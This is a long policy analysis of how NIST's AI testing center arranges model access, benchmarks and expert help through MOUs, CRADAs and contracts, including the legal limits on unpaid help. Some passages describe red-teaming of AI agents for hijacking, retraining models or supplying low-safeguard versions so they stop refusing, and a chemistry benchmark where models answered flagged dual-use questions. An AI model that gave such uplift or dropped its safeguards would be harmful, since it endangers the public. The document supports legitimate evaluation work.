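NIST pays for the NCCoE's day-to-day labor through a procurement contract and uses CRADAs to borrow products and the experts who know them best, so only the vendors' part of the work is unfunded. MITRE's research center must be free of conflicts of interest, which probably makes it easier for competing companies to lend their products to the same laboratory.

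The AI consortium does not appear to have a paid team of this kind. NIST's newer agreement with MITRE for AI centers builds on the cybersecurity contract, but those centers work on manufacturing and on protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks, not on turning the consortium's ideas into tests of advanced models.

NIST also has fewer staff to offer. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reports that the agency had lost more than 700 positions since the start of 2025. Its Information Technology Laboratory, whose facilities the NCCoE uses, lost about 89 people in a year and had 289 left. If the cuts continue, even the NCCoE may find it harder to use what vendors lend.

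### A larger project with no final guide

Another NCCoE project looks more like the AI consortium. It helps organizations move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption and digital signatures designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. The NCCoE called for partners in October 2021 and started with 14 in July 2022. By September 2025 it had more than 50, including HSBC, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency, according to the slides *Considerations for Achieving Cryptographic Agility* (Newhouse, 2025).

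Some partners tested whether their products could work together when using the new methods. A server and a browser from different companies can't set up a secure connection if they interpret the same method differently. *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography Quantum Readiness* (Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues, 2023), a 100-page draft on this work, was published 26 months after the call for partners. It covers web connections, remote logins, digital certificates and the specialized devices that store encryption keys. Employees of Amazon, Microsoft, Samsung and several smaller firms helped write it.

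In August 2026, almost five years after the call, the project still had no final practice guide. The NCCoE's *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the project's official page, says that updates to the drafts will come out as shorter papers. The partners also advised NIST on a white paper about how organizations can replace one encryption method with another without interrupting their systems, and NIST thanks them in the acknowledgments.

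The larger membership may have made the project harder to finish, but the post-quantum standards it was testing were also changing. NIST did not approve the first three until August 2024, so the partners began by testing drafts. Even without a final guide, they published tests with named contributors, which the AI consortium has not done.

Companies still want to join. In March 2026, QuSecure, a security company, announced its participation in a press release that called it "the market leader in post-quantum cybersecurity" (The Quantum Insider, 2026).

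### Which conditions AI testing can meet

The NCCoE's projects benefited from a well-defined task, vendors with products to demonstrate, a laboratory, and paid staff to integrate those products. Their results were also unlikely to seriously harm any vendor. AI testing can meet some of these conditions, but the last is very difficult to meet when the product is an advanced model.

The well-defined task would be the easiest feature for NIST to copy. NIST could ask for the parts of one agent-hijacking test instead of help with AI evaluation in general: realistic office files, a program that generates attacks, software that records what the agent does, and people to check the results. It could then accept two or three members for each part. The 2026 task groups are closer to this approach, though their assignments are still broader.

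The NCCoE's zero trust partners could also work from principles NIST had already published, and its post-quantum partners were implementing specific mathematical methods. AI testers have no comparable agreement on how much help with a biological weapon is too much, or which test best measures that help. A consortium would have to settle some of these questions before its members could build anything.

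Companies that sell security products for AI have much the same reason to take part as the zero trust vendors. NIST told those vendors in its notice that they would learn that their products worked with the other participants' products. A company with a filter that blocks malicious instructions would probably be glad to have NIST show it working in a realistic office.

The developer of an advanced AI model faces a risk that the NCCoE's vendors did not face when they showed that their firewalls and login systems could work together. If a test of biological knowledge shows that a new model lent to the consortium gives expert help with making a virus, the developer may have to delay the model's release, and its competitors in the working group may learn why.

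The NCCoE published some unflattering findings. In the zero trust guide, Borchert and colleagues name products that could not exchange information and security functions that particular systems lacked. But they mostly describe these as missing connections between products, not as defects in one company's product. They also tried to include something from every vendor and did not rank the 19 systems. In the post-quantum tests, any incompatibility involved two products, and the companies could fix it in the laboratory before customers ran into it.

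The need for a laboratory is a smaller obstacle, because the AI testing center already has its simulated office and models can run elsewhere, as some of the cloud services in the zero trust project did. But remote access could reveal NIST's secret tests to the developer, because the questions pass through the developer's servers unless the two sides make special arrangements.

The NCCoE's contract would also need changes. Under its template, NIST and the members agree not to modify or reverse engineer products lent by other members. This is reasonable for projects that connect finished products, but AI testers sometimes retrain a model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, which would modify the product.

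### Showing that something works and looking for danger

Even if NIST met all these conditions, it could not use the NCCoE's approach to test dangerous models, because a demonstration and a safety test need different kinds of evidence. The zero trust team only had to find one combination of products that worked and explain how to set it up. A safety tester has to look for the combination of prompts and tools that makes a model most dangerous, and an attempt to get around the model's safeguards may succeed even after 100 others have failed.

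The NCCoE can also replace a vendor or do without it. If one firewall company refuses to take part, another can usually take its place, and the guide will be nearly as useful. But if the government wants to know whether a particular company's new model can carry out cyberattacks, it can't test a competitor's model instead. So the developer has much more power over the test than any one vendor had over the zero trust project.

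The NCCoE's approach would suit a project on using AI securely. Members could lend AI agents, filters and monitoring tools, and a paid team could install them in a simulated company and attack them. NIST could then publish instructions for the setups that best resisted the attacks. Businesses could use these to protect their own agents, but the government would need another way to find out how dangerous a new model is before its release.

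## The separate agreements used to test specific models

Article 4.6 of the consortium agreement leaves the testing of specific models for national security concerns to separate agreements. The testing center has two main kinds of these agreements. Developers lend it their models, at first under memorandums of understanding (MOUs), and other organizations supply test questions, data and software under research or data agreements. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations of developers' models, some of them still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

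### Why the consortium could not easily hold the results

Suppose a developer lent the consortium an unreleased model, and a working group found that the model could break into well-defended company networks. Members exchange all the results of their joint research, so the developer's competitors would learn how capable the model was before its customers did. If each of 290 members had named just three people in its agreement, about 870 people could expect to see the finding. Any of them could accidentally reveal it to someone who wanted to use the model for an attack.

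The developer's rivals would also help decide how to test the model. They have an incentive to favor tests that make their own models look safer, and the developer has an incentive to favor easy tests. NIST's consortium manager could overrule both, but only after noticing the problem.

Some findings might also be classified, and many members probably have no staff with security clearances. The consortium accepts foreign organizations too.

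NIST would have had to negotiate a separate agreement with each developer even if it had written an exception for sensitive tests into the standard text. Each test would have needed its own rules on who could use the model, see the results and publish them.

Under its May 2026 notice, NIST may run separate research groups on national security with some members, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026). NIST alone decides who takes part, and those members must meet additional security requirements. NIST put off setting the requirements for classified work until after the relaunch.

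A restricted group of five or six members could keep a secret much better than the whole consortium, but NIST has not announced one. The revived chemical and biological security group is the most obvious candidate, though NIST describes the group's job as sharing insights on evaluation and mentions no special rules for joining.

Federal specialists can help without joining the consortium. The departments of Energy and Commerce agreed in a memorandum that staff from the Energy Department's national laboratories would take part in joint AI work but would need a separate agreement to join the consortium (DOE and DOC, 2024).

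### What each kind of agreement provides

In its March 2026 briefing, NIST divided the center's partnerships into two groups, with MOUs in one and CRADAs and "DTAs" (data transfer agreements) in the other. Under a DTA, one organization gives another data for a stated purpose, and they don't have to do research together. The table below is based on that briefing, with an added column on money.

| Agreement | What the partner supplies | What comes out | Money |
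|---|---|---|---|
| MOU with a developer | Models before and after release, and a waiver of terms of service | Confidential results, better safeguards and better testing methods | NIST mentions none |
| Single-partner CRADA | Private benchmarks, data or software | Research results and improved benchmarks that the center can share | The partner may pay NIST, but NIST may not pay the partner |
| Data transfer agreement | Proprietary data, for example on how AI use is spreading | Analysis by the center | NIST mentions none |

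An MOU usually records what two parties intend to do and gives neither of them much to enforce, whereas a CRADA is a binding contract. The center used an MOU for access to models, the most valuable thing it borrows. A developer has good reason to prefer an MOU, since it is unlikely to want a contractual duty to hand over every new model, and the center gets access sooner if it doesn't insist on that duty.

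NIST's briefing is unclear about how many developers had signed by March 2026. Its entry reads "3 MOUs with Frontier labs, UK AISI, GSA". This could mean three developers plus the British AI institute and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. It could also mean only three MOUs altogether.

### Models from the developers

Anthropic and OpenAI signed first. NIST announced their memoranda of understanding on August 29, 2024, in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Under the agreements, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after public release, study their capabilities and risks with the company, and suggest safety improvements. It planned to work closely with its British counterpart on the suggestions.

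A spokesperson said NIST declined to release the MOUs because of "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). Outsiders therefore can't tell how many days before a release the center receives a model, or whether the developer can stop the center from publishing a result.

Developers often provide the center with versions of their models that have reduced safeguards or none, which lets testers measure knowledge and refusals separately. If an ordinary version refuses 90 of 100 difficult biology questions, its refusals mostly work, but the tester needs a version that never refuses to find out whether the model knows those 90 answers.

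The first documented test under the MOUs was of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on October 22, 2024, 54 days after NIST announced the agreement. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes how the American and British institutes tested the model together before its release. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms this and adds that the company also worked with METR on an independent assessment. So a developer can get an outside test without the government, and METR can work with both developers and the government.

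US AISI and UK AISI (2024) included unusually practical details in their technical report on the Claude test. The American institute used a language model to grade the answers in its safeguard tests. This is much cheaper than having an expert read every answer, but the grader can make mistakes, so the institute explained how it had developed the grader and printed the instructions it gave the model. Other testers could then examine or reuse the method. The report came out on November 19, four weeks after the Claude model's release, too late to help customers decide whether to use Claude on its first day.

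The two institutes also tested OpenAI's o1 before its release on December 5, 2024, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. In both cases the developer mainly contributed early access to its model, which nobody else could supply.

In July 2025 the center red-teamed the security of OpenAI's agents, including ChatGPT Agent. It examined what an attacker could do to an innocent user, whereas earlier tests had mostly covered what a malicious user could do with a model. CyberScoop reported that the center found two new vulnerabilities. OpenAI called the work a preliminary step into a new area and said it wanted to continue. It also said the center had by then spent more than a year evaluating the company's models for their abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology.

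The agreements also outlasted the administration that made them. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*, published in September 2025, presented the collaboration as a way to protect American companies from AI security risks, a task President Trump had given the center in the AI Action Plan. Under President Biden, NIST had presented it as a contribution to AI safety, although the developers supplied much the same things under both administrations.

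On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said that the agreements covered testing before and after release, supported work in classified environments, and allowed evaluators from other agencies to take part. The center had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to match the new administration's instructions. NIST calls the new documents "agreements", so they may not be MOUs, and it did not publish them with the announcement. Later in May the Commerce Department removed the section of its website that described the three agreements, and Transformer reported that the department gave no explanation.

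### Test questions, data and software from other groups

Most of the center's other partners don't have an advanced model to lend. Those NIST named in March 2026 include METR, SecureBio, RAND (a research organization), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (a Washington think tank), Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Illinois and Scale AI (a company that builds tests for AI models). NIST did not say which had signed a CRADA and which a data transfer agreement.

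The University of Illinois is also a consortium member. A member that signs a second agreement presumably wants something that the standard consortium agreement makes difficult, such as keeping a test set from the other members or keeping the usual option to license an invention. A single-partner CRADA allows both, because NIST negotiates the terms with only one organization.

DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI released on October 28, 2026, is the clearest example of what such a CRADA can produce. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale asked the center which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Scale could build good tests, and the government knew more about the risks and could bring the right people together.

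DualChem has 600 realistic dual-use questions on subjects such as designing and synthesizing molecules. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Many older tests instead use plainly harmful requests and measure how often the model refuses.

Scale tested about 30 advanced models on the benchmark. On average, they answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent. The models' assessments of how serious a question was often differed from the experts'. The models usually answered questions even when they identified them as potentially dual-use. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they did not.

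Scale's research lead told FedScoop that the company wanted to learn how much a model could help a novice. The published scores are only indirect evidence of that. A model that answers 67 percent of the questions correctly may still be of little use to someone who can't tell which answers are wrong or lacks the laboratory skill to use the right ones. Measuring the help directly would require an uplift study.

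The center and Scale announced their CRADA in February 2025, so the first benchmark took about 20 months. The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet took less than two months, but Anthropic had already built the model, while Scale and the center had to choose a subject and then write and check the questions. Developers release many new models in 20 months, so that is too slow for a test meant to answer an urgent question about one of them. The delay matters less for a benchmark that the center can use on each new model, provided the questions stay secret.

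Scale sells testing to governments and companies, so it has a commercial reason to do this without being paid. Like the security vendors at the NCCoE, it got to show what it could do. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, called the project a possible "blueprint" and said the company could build similar tests in any other area the government cared about.

Fenkell also said Scale had kept the questions out of models' training data. Keeping them secret is harder when a test runs on the developer's servers. The center's CRADA with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes open-source software, addresses this problem. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the two will study ways to evaluate AI systems when the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential.

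OpenMined contributes its software, including PySyft, a program that lets people analyze data they can't see. The owner keeps the data on its own computers, the researcher sends instructions for the analysis, and the owner decides which results to release. In a test of an AI model, the center would not want the developer to read its questions, and the developer would not want to hand over its model. With suitable software, they could run the test in a protected environment and release only the score. So far NIST has announced research into such methods but no finished system, which developers would have to trust with some of their most valuable property.

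### Specialists from other agencies

For some tests, the center needs people who already work for the government. For instance, whether a model's answer about nuclear material is correct may be classified, so the center can't ask a university or private company to grade it.

The institute draws on other government agencies through Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), a task force it set up in late 2024. CDO Magazine's *US AI Safety Institute Establishes New Government AI Taskforce for National Security* (2024) reported that the task force's subjects included nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The first members included parts of the Defense Department, ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency and the National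 Institutes of Health.

Only federal agencies belong to TRAINS, so it avoids most of the consortium's problems with competitors. Its members help with evaluations and give feedback on them, and the center passes findings to agencies that can use them. The published descriptions list no separate budget. TRAINS specialists still need a model to test, so the agreements with developers remain necessary.

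### The halt to published assessments

In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. This followed a June 2 executive order that created another way for the government to test models. Under the order, developers may voluntarily give the government access to an advanced model up to 30 days before its wider release. An earlier draft reportedly set the limit at 90 days.

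The order gave much of the work to other parts of the government. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to develop a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. They would also decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The NSA's director would decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

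A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarized the story, said the instruction came amid concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Officials disagreed about the change, and some thought the order had given a new group work that the center was already doing.

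Lawmakers objected within weeks. The Associated Press dated their questions to August, but Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, had already complained on June 26. In a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Budd (2026) argued that published findings help other researchers and the companies that build models and benchmarks. He supported the NSA's role but wanted it to work alongside the center. He asked the White House to let the center keep testing and, "to the extent possible", publish its findings.

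Budd's best example was the center's work on Chinese models. The center had published an assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro on May 1, a month before the order, and had earlier reported serious security weaknesses in other DeepSeek models. The case for secrecy is weak here because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. The center doesn't need a confidential agreement to test them, and attackers can study them too. A public warning mainly helps businesses that are deciding whether to use a DeepSeek model.

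The case for withholding results is stronger for an unreleased American model, especially if a report would show attackers which weaknesses to look for. Still, the center could describe such findings in general terms after the developer had fixed the problem. The 2024 reports show that it could publish useful findings about a model without losing the developer's cooperation.

The halt probably affected the developers less than everyone else. The center already shared results with them in confidence and could keep doing so. Other testers lost the chance to learn from its methods, and outsiders lost most of their evidence about whether the agreements were producing good work.

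### What is known to be operating in late 2026

Two people familiar with the center's work told Transformer that it was still testing developers' models in the summer. But Transformer also reported a sign that the center's tests were contributing less than the British institute's. OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none that the American center had found.

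This is only modest evidence, since the developers choose what to put in these documents and the center's results are confidential. But the British institute presumably handles secrets too, and the developers still credited it. The American center had found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's agents a year earlier, so it could clearly do this kind of work. The British institute's much larger staff and budget may explain much of the difference.

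It is unclear how the center's agreements fit with the new voluntary system. The White House said on August 3 that it had finalized a framework for evaluating advanced models, but it did not release the document, the measures it would use or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. Transformer had heard that the center would play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards. If so, the new system could use models supplied under the existing agreements, or developers could end up giving the same model to two groups of government testers.

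Later in September, Trump asked leading AI companies to do "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reported that by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

There is better evidence that the research agreements are active. Scale released DualChem in October and told FedScoop that it was having productive discussions with the center about further work that it could not describe. The center also continues to publish guidance on testing methods. It announced a draft on uplift on November 24 in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and the draft is open for comments until February 22, 2027.

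## What these agreements cannot buy

The testing center can borrow an unreleased model under an MOU and a private benchmark under a CRADA, but it can't use either agreement to hire four specialists for the first two weeks of March. This is partly because the law bars the government from paying a CRADA partner or using a CRADA for what is really a purchase. The consortium agreement also leaves out terms that a contract could lawfully include, such as a deadline or a warranty. No agreement can ensure that an unpaid organization will put the government ahead of its paying clients or be independent of the companies whose models it tests.

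### Bills the government may not pay

The ban on paying a CRADA partner covers every kind of cost. If the center and a university study agent hijacking together, and the university spends $40,000 on access to a company's AI models, the center can't reimburse the university or pay the student who ran the attacks under the CRADA.

The center could probably buy the access itself, under an ordinary contract with the AI company, and let the university use the center's account. But then the center would need the $40,000 in its own budget and would have to follow the purchasing rules.

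Nor may the center use a CRADA to obtain a service that it wants mainly for itself, such as monthly red-teaming.

### When free help is illegal

If a company donated a monthly red-teaming service to the center, the donation would conflict with the Antideficiency Act, the main law that keeps federal agencies from spending more than Congress has given them. Under the act, officials "may not accept voluntary services" except in emergencies that threaten human life or property. Read literally, this seems to outlaw the consortium, whose members all work without pay.

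GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006), a reference work on federal budget law, explains why it doesn't. Congress first passed the ban in 1884 to prevent claims from junior employees who had volunteered for overtime at their agencies' request and later sought pay for it. An agency could use up its budget, let people go on working, and leave Congress with a bill it felt morally bound to pay.

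In 1913 the Attorney General decided that a retired Army officer could run a government school without extra pay. He distinguished "voluntary" from "gratuitous" services, as GAO and the Justice Department still do. A voluntary service is one that somebody provides without any agreement and might later charge for. If both sides agree in advance that the service is free, it is gratuitous, and an agency may accept it unless the law fixes a salary for the job.

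One of GAO's examples closely resembles the consortium. In 1940, a private body created by social science associations offered to help the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, write studies of census data. GAO found no violation in the arrangement, under which the department supplied space and equipment and both sides agreed that the work would cost the government nothing.

Before starting work, a volunteer has to sign a statement that they expect no payment and give up any future claim to it. Four people worked unpaid for the Treasury Department in 2010 and 2011, three of them writing daily briefings on European financial markets. The Treasury had never intended to pay them and argued that they had waived payment orally. GAO's *Department of the Treasury--Acceptance of Voluntary Services* (2014) concluded that accepting their work without signed waivers broke the law.

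A signed CRADA largely solves this problem because, under a 1928 GAO decision, services provided under a formal contract are not "voluntary". Informal help is riskier. If a member's researcher grades test answers as a favor to a friend at the center, and no agreement names her, the center has accepted much the same kind of help as the Treasury did. This may be one reason NIST insists that members name even people who help only briefly. Officials have good reason to be careful, since the Antideficiency Act is the only federal budget statute with both civil and criminal penalties.

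### Outside money and the size of a program

Even when free help is lawful, an agency can't use it to expand without limit. If Congress gives a program $10 million, the program may spend no more than that. An agency that raised another $5 million from companies and ran a $15 million program would be "augmenting" its appropriation. Unless a statute lets the agency keep outside money, the agency normally has to send it to the Treasury's general fund and needs a new appropriation to get it back.

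GAO mostly applies this rule to money and uses the ban on voluntary services for labor. As GAO acknowledges, the distinction isn't very logical. If a friend washes your car for free or pays for a car wash, either way you have a clean car and can spend your own money on something else. In 1987, GAO treated labor like money and suggested that an agency would augment its budget by having unpaid welfare recipients do work that it normally paid its own staff to do.

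Congress has made an exception to the rule for CRADAs. Under the U.S. Code, a laboratory may "accept, retain, and use funds, personnel, services, and property" from its partner, so NIST can keep the consortium's membership fees and use the members' labor.

The exception covers only work under the agreement, so NIST can't treat a partner's contribution as a general donation. In a 1991 decision, GAO let transport companies install computers at the headquarters of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated transport prices, so that the commission could read the prices they filed electronically. But GAO told the commission to make sure its staff didn't use the machines for word processing. By the same reasoning, if a cloud company lends the center computing time for a joint study of benchmarks, the center shouldn't use the leftover hours to test an unrelated model.

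The NIH has stricter rules. Its laboratories may not use CRADA money to replace appropriated funds, or sign a CRADA solely to obtain money or equipment. They must also be ready to explain what would happen to their research if a partner suddenly withdrew. These rules don't bind NIST, but a testing center that relied on partners for most of its resources would face the same risk of sudden withdrawal, and would find it hard to publish a result that a partner disliked.

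### Promises that an agency can enforce

A consortium member promises only reasonable efforts and can leave on 30 days' notice. In a procurement contract, by contrast, an agency can set a delivery date, name the people who must do the work and specify what the report has to cover. It can also require a warranty that makes the contractor correct mistakes at its own expense, and reserve the results for its own use. If the work is poor, the agency can refuse to pay, or end the contract and hire someone else.

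A single-partner CRADA could include some of these promises, such as a schedule and a team. In NIST's 2018 template, an attached research plan sets out the tasks, and the parties can list changes to the standard terms.

But NIST would have trouble enforcing those terms, because it can't withhold payment from an unpaid partner. NIST could sue, since a CRADA is a binding contract, but it would have to show what the delay had cost, and it would probably lose the partner. Strict terms also create a legal risk. The more a CRADA resembles an order for a finished report, the easier it is for a competitor to argue, as Chem Service did, that the agreement is a purchase.

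GAO also mentions the "no-cost contract", in which the agency owes nothing and the contractor expects nothing from the government. In a 1928 case, a firm transcribed the Federal Trade Commission's public hearings for free in return for the exclusive right to sell the transcripts. This works if the contractor can make money from the job another way, but a company that tested an unreleased model in confidence would have nothing to sell afterward.

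Paid contractors also miss deadlines and write bad reports, but the agency can at least withhold payment.

### Paying clients and independence

Lending specialists can be expensive. If staff time costs a firm $125 an hour, lending four people full-time for two weeks costs $40,000, and the firm also loses whatever clients would have paid for those 320 hours. A firm might accept that in a quiet month, but if a bank calls on the third day about intruders in its network, the firm will probably send its specialists to the bank.

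Independence is a harder problem because many of the organizations that can test advanced models work for AI developers or would like to. A firm that hopes to win a developer's business has a reason to soften its criticism. A firm that sells benchmarks might offer the government the one on which its biggest client does best, perhaps without noticing the bias.

Under NIST's general rule, stated in its *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* (2009), an agreement must present no conflict of interest "for NIST or its research project staff". That would cover a NIST scientist who owned shares in the partner, but not necessarily a partner that worked for the developer. In the Treasury decision, GAO set a broader standard for free services, telling agencies to avoid conflicts that are "institutional and individual, actual and perceived".

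GAO also warned that only federal employees may perform some government functions. An outside team could count how many networks a model broke into, but officials should decide how the government responds.

Critics have attacked some nonprofit testers for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, as Curi reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026). *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questioned whether Anthropic's own arrangement for allowing independent evaluations would create meaningful oversight.

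If the government pays the testers, they depend less on developers but more on the government, which could also compromise their independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported concerns about the testing center's independence after its officials were asked to report informally to the White House. A purchase contract can bar a contractor from working for AI developers, but that rule would not protect the contractor from political pressure.

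### A two-week test with a fixed start date

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model on March 22, 2027, and the center wants to know beforehand whether the model can break into company networks. The test has to run from March 1 to March 12, and the center needs a written report by March 17 so the developer has a few days to fix any problems.

The table shows who could supply each part of the test.

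| Part | Consortium member | Single-partner CRADA | MOU with the developer | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four cyber specialists for ten working days | Possibly, but it could withdraw them | Only for joint research, and hard to enforce | Only the developer's own staff | Yes |
| Computing for the simulated networks | Possibly, for consortium research | Yes, for the joint research | Possibly, but the developer could watch the test | Yes |
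| Private test set | Possibly | Yes, the most natural source | No, since the developer would know the tasks | Yes, if the owner will sell |
| The unreleased model | No | Only if the partner is the developer | Yes, if the developer cooperates | Only if the developer will sell access |
| Staff with security clearances | Only if some already have them | Only if some already have them | Only if some already have them | Yes, the contract can require them |
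| Written report by March 17 | No | Joint findings, but the date is hard to enforce | No, the center would write it | Yes |

The consortium could contribute least to this test, because it does not evaluate commercial products and its members share their results. Members would be most useful before the test, for example by helping to work out how to score a partly successful break-in.

A purchase is the only reliable way for the center to get outside specialists and a report on fixed dates. The center could also ask for federal staff through TRAINS, the task force it leads. These staff may already have clearances and don't work for AI companies, but their own agencies may need them at the same time.

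The center can't guarantee access to a model before release by paying for it, because the developer doesn't have to sell that access. If the center hires specialists at $300 an hour and the developer delivers the model a week late, the center might have to pay $48,000 for 160 hours in which they can do nothing. A basic ordering agreement like Signature Science's would help, because the center could settle the terms in advance and place the order once it had the model.

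At the same rate, the specialists would cost $96,000 for the full two weeks. Another 40 hours of writing would add $12,000, and computing might cost $50,000, for a total of $158,000. One evaluation at that price would use about 1.6 percent of the center's $10 million allocation, but the center had completed more than 40 by May 2026, and 40 would cost $6.3 million. Some of those evaluations were probably much smaller, but the estimate still shows why free help is attractive.

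A year of the consortium's fees would cover only one such test and most of another, and NIST collects those fees for the consortium's joint work.

### Combining purchases with borrowed data and models

The center could combine agreements by paying a contractor for the specialists and the report, borrowing the test set under a CRADA, and getting the model under an MOU. NIST already works this way at the NCCoE, where MITRE's paid staff integrate products that vendors lend for free.

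The consortium agreement also allows NIST to use contractors. The NCCoE's template has a similar clause, with an appendix that names the contractors, and members can ask who is currently on the contractors' teams. NIST accepts no responsibility for the contractors' conduct. If a contractor's employee copied a member's private test set, the member might have to pursue the contractor instead of NIST. A careful member would want a confidentiality agreement with the contractor before lending anything valuable.

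The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exchange of Federal laboratory personnel with recipients of Federal funding* allows a company to be both contractor and CRADA partner if the laboratory's director finds that the subject of the CRADA is "sufficiently distinct" from the paid work. The director may consider whether the tasks, the employees or the intellectual property are the same, and whether the laboratory's contribution to the CRADA would help the company do its paid work. The company may not use money from the laboratory's own awards to pay the laboratory under the CRADA.

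Suppose the security firm that the center pays to run the March test also offers to lend its private hacking tasks under a CRADA. The same employees would be using the same tasks on the same model, so the two agreements would probably be too similar. The center would do better to cover the tasks in the paid contract. But if the firm wanted to assign different staff to help improve a chemistry benchmark, a separate CRADA would be much easier to justify.

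A company that fails this test can still join a CRADA to exchange staff, as long as the agreement includes another outside partner and the laboratory gives the company no resources. That exception could suit a consortium, which has other partners, but it wouldn't help a firm that wanted to use the center's simulated office.

Confidentiality is probably the biggest obstacle to combining agreements for an unreleased model. The developer may refuse to show the model to a contractor that also works for a rival. The owner of the test set may not want its questions to pass through the developer's servers. If some findings are classified, neither company may be able to see the full results. A contractor that satisfies everyone may be hard to find, because few firms have the necessary skills and many of those work for AI developers.

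Each extra agreement can also delay the test. If the contract, the CRADA and the MOU each have an independent 90 percent chance of being ready by March 1, the chance that all three will be ready is only about 73 percent. The center can improve those odds by signing the CRADA and choosing the contractor well before a developer offers a model.

The combination works much better for models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's. The center needs no MOU and can choose when to start. It can run the model on government computers, so the developer never sees the test questions. A paid team could use a borrowed test set with few of these complications if it had no financial interest in the result.

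### A proposal for an industry-funded clearinghouse

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, a September 2026 plan from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a federal body that would accredit AI auditing firms, oversee them and assign them to audits, so developers could not choose their auditors. The auditors would be paid, and AI companies that opted in would finance the system through fees. The federation, a policy research organization, compares this with the auditing of public companies, whose auditors need accreditation from an independent board under government oversight.

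The American testing center and its British counterpart have both tested models before release, so the federation overstates its case when it argues that AI safety claims still rely "entirely" on tests by the developers or by outside firms they choose. But developers decide whether to give the two centers access, and the American center no longer publishes its assessments, so customers often have little to rely on beyond the tests that developers run or arrange.

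Neutral assignment of auditors would address the conflict of interest better than anything in a CRADA. If developers can't choose their auditors, auditors have less reason to write lenient reports to win more work. Fees would also pay auditors for the tests, so they wouldn't have to fit the testing around work for paying clients.

NIST couldn't set up such a system just by asking developers to pay the testers directly. The Small Business Administration tried something similar when it hired a contractor to help with its required annual reviews of lenders' work and had the lenders pay the contractor. The agency argued that it never handled the money. In 2004 GAO held that the arrangement improperly augmented the agency's budget, because the lenders were covering a cost that the agency should have paid from its appropriation.

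The lending case is an imperfect parallel because NIST has no comparable legal duty to test every advanced model. A federal clearinghouse whose official task was auditing would be much closer to the lending case, and Congress would be wise to specify who could collect the fees and how they could be spent.

The proposal is weaker on political independence. The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and exposed them to more partisan influence. It therefore proposes that private firms conduct the audits under federal oversight. But the clearinghouse would decide which firms to accredit, so an administration that distrusted evaluators with ties to effective altruism might try to deny them accreditation.

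Because the fees are optional, developers would also need a reason to join. A company that expected a good result might pay for an audit to show customers, but one that expected a bad result could stay out unless customers or the law required an audit.
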